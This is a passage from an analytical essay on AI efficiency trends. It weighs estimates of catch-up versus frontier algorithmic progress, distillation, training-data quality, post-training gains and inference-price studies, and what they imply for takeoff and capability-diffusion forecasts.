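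At a score of 45, the line starts with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 after a very large training run. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 with roughly a tenth of the estimated training compute. The gap arose because the two companies used very different amounts of compute to reach a similar score, not because AI software improved tenfold in that week. The fitted line falls about 330-fold in less than seven months, which converts to a yearly rate of 30,000-fold.

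### How far one model can move the result

Scher tested his lines by removing one model at a time, then choosing the record-setting models again and refitting. Depending on which model he removed, the yearly rate ranged from about 8-fold to about 17,000-fold at a score of 40, and from 1.2-fold to 10-million-fold at a score of 10. At every score except 10, the weighted rates stayed at about eightfold or higher. The exact rate depends on a handful of models, but at those scores compute requirements fell faster than threefold a year whichever model he removed.

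His results also depend on which compute estimates he includes. With only the most confident ones, the median is 13-fold and the weighted mean is 47-fold. With all of them, the median rises to 70-fold, and the rate at a score of 50 rises to more than 10 quadrillion-fold a year because the data then include Grok 4.

The method also looks for the lowest compute estimate, and some estimates are low only because they are wrong. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of about 200-fold a year, until he found errors in the recorded compute of a couple of models. Smaller errors are harder to find. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the model with the lowest estimate among ten equally efficient ones will appear about three times as efficient as it is. Developers release more models every year, so the lowest estimate tends to fall over time even without better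 software.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that Qwen2.5-72B was trained with 8.6e24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, outperforms it but was trained with only 7.8e23 FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction, or about 46-fold a year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B reasons before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. Alibaba also reported using distillation for the Qwen 3 generation. These differences make the comparison poor evidence that the underlying algorithms improved 11-fold, though it is still good evidence that catch-up can be fast.

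### What the critics objected to

One critic in the forum discussion of Scher's study argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest openly released model of 2024, were responsible for the result. The critic thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so the next developer could easily reach the same level with less. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

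Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, though that is still a large drop from removing two models. Scher added that OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and had plausibly used less compute, but he had no good estimate of how much. Including o1 would have made the steepest line less steep.

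Missing models also affect the results for the lowest scores. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably reached some of those scores earlier, but Scher lacked either their compute or their index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3. Using GPT-4 in place of a smaller model makes the starting compute too high and the line too steep.

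The critic also thought that newer models had benefited from training aimed at the benchmarks, and perhaps from seeing test questions in their training data. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index he used gives considerable weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test questions to stop developers from gaming the index.

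They disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher measured these at their highest reasoning effort, so his method counts the reduction in training compute but not the extra compute used for each answer. He compared the change to the arrival of the transformer, which everyone counts as progress. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total resources a capability requires, but that it no longer is with reasoning models.

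Scher answered that the cost of running a model rarely stops anyone who wants to misuse it, and cited experiments in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a reasonable defence if the question is who can obtain a dangerous capability. It is much weaker for takeoff, because a company may want to run very many AI researchers, and the compute each one needs limits how many it can run.

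Most of these problems push the measured rate up. Scher treats his results as rough evidence and estimates overall catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic found 16-fold to 26-fold a year believable, though perhaps slightly high, for the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, and agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues got a median of 10-fold from nearly the same method on a different capability scale. About 10-fold seems more likely to me than 60-fold, because the 60-fold figure depends so much on one row of the table.

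### Two forecasts that nobody can score

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. The critic thought a bet would take more time than it was worth, but gave a forecast in the same terms. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8e24 FLOP. They were predicting the least compute that anyone would have used to train a model with a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

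| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | Fall in one year | 80 per cent interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9e23 | 20× | 1.9e22 to 1.9e24 |
| The critic | 3e23 | 13× | 6e22 to 1e24 |

The forecasts are close, although the critic expected this target to overstate true catch-up progress.

A score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index no longer means what it did under version 3.0. Artificial Analysis retired that version in December 2025 and dropped three of its ten tests from the next one. VentureBeat reported that the best models had scored 73 on the old scale and scored 50 or below on the new one. By April 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a score of 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026), a third-party listing.

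The leading models didn't reach 65 on the new scale either. GPT-5.5 led with 60 at the end of April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in early August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, after further changes to the tests, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53. Read literally, the forecasts were now about a capability beyond the best of these models, which neither forecaster intended.

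Someone could still settle the question by running the ten old tests on 2026 models trained with little compute. This is possible because the prompts and datasets for the three dropped tests are public, but newer models may therefore have trained on the questions. Someone could instead use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which places different benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model's score as 144, so they would look for the model that reached 144 by the deadline with the least training compute. Both approaches need reliable compute figures, which many developers don't publish.

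A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. The Qwen model is very likely more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But if Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5-72B, and the model uses all its parameters for every token, training took about 2.9e24 FLOP. That is only a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took, and it falls outside both forecasters' intervals. To match Scher's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train the model on only about 1.2 trillion tokens.

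### Why followers can move faster than leaders

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Ordinary text contains only the word that came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every alternative, or write worked answers to problems that rarely appear on the web. The student therefore learns more from each example and needs less compute.

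Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI describes an early case of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, but BERT had to be trained first. The two models together took about 103 per cent of BERT's compute, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach that capability for the first time.

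Distillation saves compute for a developer that is catching up and can learn from a better model, but the leading developer has no such model. As Ho points out, if the largest training run so far used 1e25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute but can't use another 1e25 FLOP to reach a higher capability.

A leading company can distil its own models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. To measure frontier progress in such a case, we would have to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Synthetic data, training text that models produce, raises the same accounting problem.

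Followers also gain from imitation, because once one company has shown that a method works, others know it is worth the effort and can skip many of the failed experiments. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed within months with R1. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Mowshowitz (2025) calls this a well-timed "fast follow" and estimates that DeepSeek was really about eight months behind. He also reports DeepSeek's own view that open models had fallen further behind closed ones since R1. The compute needed to match an old capability can fall quickly while the capability gap grows, because the leaders keep improving too.

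It is unclear how much of the measured catch-up rate comes from distillation. If it were the main cause, the sixfold estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues should have risen when they included distilled models, but it fell slightly. But developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the main estimate may also include some distilled models.

Scher objects to excluding distilled models when measuring catch-up, since followers will keep learning from existing models. He is right about the catch-up rate, but the exclusion makes sense when measuring frontier progress. The AI Futures developer who estimated a gain of 6.3-fold a year ruled out distillation for that reason.

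### Which rate belongs in which model

The frontier rate is the right input for a takeoff model. Davidson's thresholds for automating cognitive work lie far beyond any existing training run, so the first developer to reach them will have no model at that level to learn from. Using Scher's 20-fold rate instead of a threefold one would cut the time for software alone to cover four orders of magnitude from 8.4 years to about 3.1. With research labour growing 2.4-fold a year, it would also raise r, the estimated returns to research, from 1.28 to about 3.5, although much of the added efficiency would come from copying results that leaders had already produced.

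The frontier rate could still exceed the catch-up rate, because some innovations may help more in larger training runs than in the smaller ones followers use. Scher also notes that better algorithms become especially valuable at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, though he doubts that returns diminish as steeply on practical tasks as they do for loss.

Catch-up progress enters a takeoff model once a company has trained an AI system that can do research. The company can then distil that system into smaller ones and run more copies on the same chips. The number of copies depends on the compute needed to run each one, which a fall in training compute doesn't measure directly.

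For a model of how capabilities spread, the catch-up rate is the right one, with distillation included. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 1e26 FLOP, and a small group can afford 1e24. The group has to wait for a hundredfold fall in the compute required:

| Catch-up rate a year | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years |
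| 20× | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years |
| 200× | 10 months |

Scher's interval of 2-fold to 200-fold therefore covers times from less than a year to more than six years. Even so, if the gain is sixteenfold rather than threefold, governments have two and a half fewer years to prepare. Ho gives the example of a model that could help novices develop biological weapons. Soon afterwards, novices might be able to train such a model themselves.

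These waiting times depend on followers still being able to learn from the leaders. Another participant in the discussion of Scher's study argued that if cheap distillation explains the fast rate, the outlook for governance is less dire, because someone must train the expensive original before anyone can make a cheap copy. A developer that keeps its best model internal, or restricts who can use it, also keeps those without access from distilling it. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If leading companies did this widely, catch-up could slow even if their own software kept improving at the same rate.

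## How much of the measured gain comes from better training data?

Distillation mainly helps followers, but other ways of improving training data help leaders too. If better data accounts for most software progress, as Anson Ho suspects in his essay for Epoch AI, takeoff modelers have to consider whether automated researchers could keep improving data as well as algorithms.

### Why better data looks like better algorithms

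The usual measurements record a model's training compute, release date and capability. Training on a page of advertising takes as many FLOP as training on a page of a physics textbook, so the quality of the text doesn't affect the recorded compute. Suppose a developer uses the same code to train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one in 2023 on raw web pages and one in 2025 on carefully chosen ones. The newer model scores higher with equal compute. A regression attributes the difference to the two years between them, and people call it algorithmic progress.

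The measurements also leave out most of the resources used to improve the data. They count the FLOP used to train the model itself, but not experts' fees or the compute used to filter the text or train a teacher model.

### How developers improve their data

Most filtering starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took 240 trillion tokens from it and removed spam and repetitive pages with simple rules. They then deleted duplicates, scored the remaining documents with a small classifier and kept the top 10 per cent. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the original.

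Removing duplicates can make training data worse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared 96 snapshots of the web and deleted any page that also appeared in a later one. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots, but the remaining pages were worse than the deleted ones and had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

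Developers also choose how to mix their sources. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, reports that one web dataset gave better results on academic tests and another on common-sense tests, and that the developers settled on a 60:40 blend. Mixing doesn't always help. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and other selected sources raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three loosely filtered datasets but lowered the score by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline.

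Companies pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and worked reasoning that demonstrate skills rarely shown on web pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. AI models can also write synthetic data, such as exercises with solutions, in any quantity. Reinforcement-learning environments let a model practise in a simulated setting, such as a copy of a shopping website or a computer terminal, and reward it when it completes the task.

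The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition, since a better filter is itself an algorithm.

### Millidge's argument

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) makes the best-known case that most of the gain comes from data. It compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which is far more capable despite having almost the same architecture and training method. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

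He also argues that few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect. His main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on good data. Spending on training data is further evidence. Surge AI and Scale AI, two companies that supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers.

Millidge defines high-quality data as data that matches the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, the tests used to evaluate them. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than a model trained on high-quality data, but nobody measures that knowledge. On this view, much of the measured gain comes from teaching models what the benchmarks test, which overlaps with the concern about training for benchmarks.

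Millidge's evidence is thin, and he describes it as "theoretically just vibes". His comparison with Qwen3 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Ho finds the general argument persuasive but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Millidge suggests testing the argument directly by training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, with the same compute, and he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the design.

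### Changing only the data

Li and colleagues had already run experiments of this kind for datasets of the same period. At each of several model sizes, they kept the design and training code fixed and changed only the data. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU, the academic exam, after training on about 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 45.8 per cent after training on 2 trillion tokens, which took about seven times as much compute.

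The saving depends on the test. The two models were about equal across a core set of 22 tasks, but Llama 2 was ahead across all 53. Meta also used its own training recipe, so the models differ in more than their data. Li's team made a cleaner comparison between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Penedo's team released in the same month. With the same recipe, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline beat one trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu on all three measures, which is a compute-equivalent gain of more than two between two new datasets.

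The gain doesn't seem to come from leaked test questions. When Li's team removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent.

FineWeb-Edu was a large improvement on some tests. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on different datasets. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the model trained on Matrix, the next-best dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion to match it. With model size fixed, compute is proportional to tokens, so the compute-equivalent gain was about eight. Both models were still weak, since guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU. FineWeb-Edu raised the average score across all tests by only about 2 per cent compared with FineWeb, the broader dataset from which it was selected.

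Selecting educational pages also changed which text the model predicted well. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the one trained on FineWeb was better on general web pages and social media. FineWeb-Edu also did better on WikiText-103, one of the datasets behind the threefold estimate. Choosing different training data can therefore look like software progress in a study of text prediction too.

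### Old recipes with new data

The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment very similar to the one Millidge proposed. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained the combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

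At 1e19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold (1.51-fold a year), and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

The two gains partly overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but changing both recipe and data gave about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. New data alone gave 12-fold. The researchers describe the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores, but that doesn't guarantee that the compute savings multiply.

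Even the combined rate, 0.45 log points a year, is only about 40 per cent of the usual estimate of threefold a year, or 1.10 log points. The researchers suggest that some innovations matter only in larger models or with longer texts. They also left out synthetic and expert-written data, so data's true contribution could be larger. They did only limited tuning of the older and newer recipes, so they consider the estimate for recipes less certain than its error bars imply.

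Measuring efficiency alone may also undervalue work on model design. Much of that work went into keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, and small experiments can't show those benefits.

### Filtering helps less as compute grows

Filtering improves the average page but leaves fewer pages. This helps a developer who has only enough compute to train on a small part of the web. With more compute, the developer has to reuse the filtered pages, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports this pattern for models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the top 10 to 20 per cent of the data worked best in short training runs and worst in runs 20 times as long.

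Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, extended the test with language models. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They trained models of several sizes for many passes through each version. The unfiltered data gave the worst loss at low compute, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered data never overtook most of the filtered versions.

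Large models could learn even from documents with their words in random order, which eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model when added to its training data. The researchers suggest that "France" and "Paris" appearing together still carries some information, and that a large enough model can separate useful patterns from useless ones.

Larger collections of data need much more compute before filtering stops helping. For a model with a billion parameters, filtering stopped helping after about one pass through the unfiltered data when the sample had 670 million tokens, and after ten passes when it had 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered data would beat using a standard filter at about 1e30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the 5e26 FLOP they estimate for the largest pretraining runs. The prediction extends a trend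 from samples less than a ten-thousandth the size of the full collection. It is also based on loss rather than capability, and excludes synthetic data and post-training.

Li's team found that the best datasets for small models were usually also the best for larger ones, which seems to conflict with this result. But they gave every model a pool of raw text about 57 times as large as the amount it trained on, so even the larger models didn't run short of good pages. Companies have a limited supply of web text. At a ratio of 57 to 1, the 240-trillion-token pool would supply a training run of only 4.2 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion. Strict filtering therefore probably saves less in the largest runs than in small experiments, though it is unclear how much less.

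### What drops out of the accounts

Training DistilBERT, the student, took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, so counting only the student's training gives a gain of about 33-fold. Counting BERT's training as well removes the saving, unless other models share the same teacher. If ten such students shared BERT, each would account for 10 per cent of BERT's training compute plus its own 3 per cent, a saving of nearly eightfold. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on whether the teacher already exists and how many models use it.

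Filtered data can also conceal a teacher model's contribution. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo's team used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Running that classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The experiments to design the whole collection took another 80,000 hours.

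That work made later training runs look very cheap. Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains on FineWeb-Edu and matches GPT-2 on the core tasks from *DataComp-LM*. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Nanochat trains on eight H100s for three hours, or 24 chip-hours, and running the classifier alone took 250 times as many. That cost is spread across many models, but none of their training costs include it.

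In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly guesses how the 600-fold fall in cost might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Reduces training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Optimisation for the hardware and set-up | 2.5× | No |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |

The cost halved about every nine months, which is close to the usual estimate of software progress but includes a sixfold fall from hardware and optimisation that mostly gets more use out of each chip. Only algorithms and data reduce the FLOP required, by 40-fold together, or 1.7-fold a year. That rate is close to the 1.57-fold a year in the experiment with old and new recipes, which also starts from GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that data accounts for slightly more than half of the 40-fold reduction on a log scale. Byrnes didn't test this split,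 but someone could do so fairly cheaply by training nanochat on the kind of web pages that GPT-2 used.

### Could automated researchers keep improving the data?

Some data work looks easy to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an AI could have found many past improvements by training small models on different data and comparing their scores. One of the smallest tests in *DataComp-LM* takes 26 hours on a single H100. Ho thinks better reinforcement-learning environments alone could lead to a software intelligence explosion, with no growth in training compute.

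But filtering can't keep producing large gains from the same web pages forever. The datasets in the 2019 to 2025 experiment were mostly selections from Common Crawl, and its researchers describe curation as using up a finite stock. Human expertise may also run out. Forethought argues that developers have so far raised data quality mainly by extracting knowledge that people already have. AI systems that surpass the best experts will have to create better examples themselves, which uses scarce compute.

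Forethought identifies another obstacle, which it calls a paradigm tax. Current models work well with the transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. If AI models invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and they may at first be worse at working with the new architecture. They could write the missing material, but that would take time and compute.

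Even so, Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it. AI can already use reinforcement learning to go beyond human examples, and it can produce better examples by thinking for longer. Automated researchers could also invent algorithms that, like people, need much less data. The central argument is that data problems slow every stage by the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

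In the research equation, this handicap lowers the constant δ and leaves the returns to research, r, unchanged. I think that is right if the handicap is constant, but the estimates of r come from years when developers were drawing on the stock of human data. If a third of the threefold yearly gain, in log points, came from using up that stock and won't recur, the estimate of r falls from 1.28 to about 0.85, which is below the threshold for acceleration. This assumes research labour grows 2.4-fold a year. Forethought accepts that forecasts have been too aggressive if better data becomes much harder to make. It expects a small effect mainly because data in many areas is already close to the best human standard, and software progress there may not have slowed.

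A lack of data could also delay the start of an explosion. The web has plenty of code but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. Millidge sees the need for so much specialised data as a reason to expect AGI slightly later.

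### Should data spending count as research?

Measuring research inputs by staff numbers leaves out the outside suppliers who do much of the data work. Millidge thinks spending on data may be growing three- to fourfold a year, like compute spending, though he says he lacks the figures to be sure. If data spending grows 3.5-fold a year and makes up a fifth of research inputs, with labour at AI companies making up the rest, total inputs grow by 0.94 log points a year. Threefold software progress then gives an r of 1.17 instead of 1.28. If data makes up half of the inputs, r is 1.04.

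A larger correction applies if the human part of data work can't be automated. Outside experts would then limit progress much as a fixed supply of compute does, because better software wouldn't produce more of them. If they supply a fifth of research inputs, only the other four fifths grow as software improves, and an r of 1.17 falls to 0.94. A reader commenting on Ho's essay for Epoch AI expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time they automate AI research, and cites this as a main reason to doubt a software-only explosion. The spending alone doesn't settle that question, because AI systems may be able to build the next environments themselves.

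## Does cheaper training also mean cheaper running, and where does post-training fit?

Nearly all the rates so far describe the compute needed to train a model. More efficient training gives a company a more capable model for the same compute, while more efficient inference (running a trained model) lets it run more copies on the same chips.

The threshold of r = 1 is based on the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, so it depends on inference efficiency. In a note to his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that inference efficiency is separate from the training efficiency he discusses. Tadepalli gives most weight to an inference estimate for the same reason.

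### How the two can move apart

Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. The cost of an answer therefore depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it writes. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per answer | Compute per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2e24 | 1,000 | 2e14 |
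| Small, trained for longer | 50 billion | 12 trillion | 3.6e24 | 1,000 | 1e14 |
| Reasoning | 100 billion | 2 trillion, then reinforcement learning | 1.3e24 | 10,000 | 2e15 |

Suppose the standard and small models answer equally well. The small one took three times as much compute to train, but the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. This tradeoff is realistic, given an estimate cited by Tadepalli that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, halving inference compute would take two to four times as much. In a study that measured only training compute, the small model would count as a loss of efficiency.

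Suppose the reasoning model does as well as an ordinary model trained with ten times the standard model's compute. Training efficiency has risen about ninefold. But developers usually enlarge the model and its dataset together, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. The ordinary model would therefore have about 3.2 times as many parameters as the standard model and use about 3.2 times as much compute per answer. The reasoning model uses ten times as much compute per answer as the standard model, so at that level of ability the company can run only about a third as many copies of it as of the larger ordinary model.

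The square root also applies to ordinary software progress. If the training compute needed for some capability falls threefold and developers keep the same ratio of parameters to tokens, the model shrinks by a factor of only 1.7, and so does the compute needed to run it. Distillation, longer training and designs that use only some of their parameters for each token can reduce the compute for running it further.

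### Working back from prices

Developers rarely publish how much compute an answer takes, so researchers look at prices. *The Price of Progress* uses old price lists recovered from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and takes the lowest price for each model. It multiplies these prices by the number of tokens each model used on each of three benchmarks. The largest data set, for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models.

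They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) + c × date

The coefficient c shows how quickly the price of a fixed score changes. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices there may not have fallen.

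Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Hosts compete, so they can't charge much more than the chips cost. The researchers also adjusted for cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
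| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| After the published hardware adjustment | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| After dividing by 1.3 for hardware | 3.5× | 3.6× |

The last row corrects a small error. According to the source for the hardware trend, performance per dollar rises by about 30 per cent a year, so the adjustment should divide by 1.3. The researchers multiplied by 0.7, as if costs had fallen by 30 per cent. The correction is tiny compared with the 90 per cent interval for the published GPQA figure, which runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

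The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model in the regression, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The researchers reply that developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold rate describes the models that were cheapest for their score, not the typical model. The rate also varies with performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

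The researchers compare their result with a study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, so it gives little support to the threefold annual rate.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold rate but thinks distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them reach scores that once required a much bigger model. If he is right, the threefold rate measures how fast small models catch up with large ones, and is a poor guide to what the first AI researcher will cost to run.

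### The best models cost more to run

*The Price of Progress* found that the first cost, the price of running whichever model had the best score, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks. The models got larger and wrote more tokens. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the price of running the benchmark was held fixed.

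Suppose a company has enough chips to run 90,000 copies of this year's best model, and next year's best model needs three times as much compute per task. The company can run 30,000 copies of the new one. If inference efficiency at that level of ability then improves threefold a year, getting back to 90,000 copies takes another year. If compute per task rises 18-fold instead, it takes more than two and a half years. A takeoff model in which each new AI system needs the same compute per task as the last would therefore start the research loop with too many AI researchers.

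### Why other price studies disagree

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for its lower figures. It measures the price of running a benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, while the earlier Epoch figures are per token. It leaves out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. It also uses nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Emberson and Roodman at Epoch later estimated that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. None of the Epoch figures excludes the effects of hardware or profit margins.

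Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied how prices moved across the whole market. One way to measure this is to track each model's own price from month to month, which gives a fall in price per token of only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This method misses most of the improvement, because companies tend to leave an old model's price alone and release a better model at a similar price.

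Zhu therefore estimated every model's capability from benchmark scores and calculated how the price of a given capability changed. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year (1.7-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 2.4). Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

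These are still prices per token. Zhu's data don't establish whether the price of a completed task fell after allowing for quality. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months, and the data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu says the data can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

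A company running AI researchers would pick the cheapest model that can do the work, so the studies of the cheapest models are more useful for a takeoff model than a market average. But the company would pay for its own chips and electricity, not the list price. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent since its launch. Outsiders can't tell how much of this fivefold fall, for a model with the same name, came from better software and how much from cheaper chips or a lower profit margin.

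### What post-training adds

Reasoning models get much of their ability from post-training, which the threefold estimate from text prediction doesn't include. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain and cost of individual post-training techniques. Most gains were between 5-fold and 30-fold on the tests where the technique helped.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
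|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Training a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training the verifier on each step of the reasoning | About 8 in mathematics, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 in coding | None | 80× |
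| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Some of these techniques mostly substitute inference compute for training compute. A company may gladly pay 200 times as much for one very good answer, but if it wants a large workforce of AI researchers, the extra cost means it can run fewer of them.

The gains also don't simply multiply when developers combine techniques. DeepMind researchers added six techniques in turn to a small version of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent. Two techniques produced most of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score when added. Davidson's team estimated the gain from the whole set at about sixfold.

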